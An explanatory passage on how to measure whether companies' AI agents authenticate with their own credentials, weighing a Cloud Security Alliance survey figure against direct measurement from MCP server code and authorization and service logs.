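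In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 68 percent of IT and security professionals could not tell an AI's actions from a person's. That figure does not measure how many agents lack their own credentials, because an agent may have one that the company's logs fail to record. The alliance is an industry association whose members include security vendors, which benefit when customers believe that their agents are out of control. This is a reason not to treat the percentage as an estimate for all companies, though the answers may still be accurate.

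Direct measurement would avoid some of these problems. Researchers can inspect the code of public MCP servers to see which login methods they support, but some of those servers may have no users, and companies' private servers would be missing. A company can measure its own systems better, using its authorization server's logs to count the agents that obtain short-lived tokens and each service's logs to count the requests that still arrive with an API key. Counting agents can give a very different result from counting requests. For example, 90 of a company's 100 agents might use OAuth while the other ten, which use API keys, make most of the requests.
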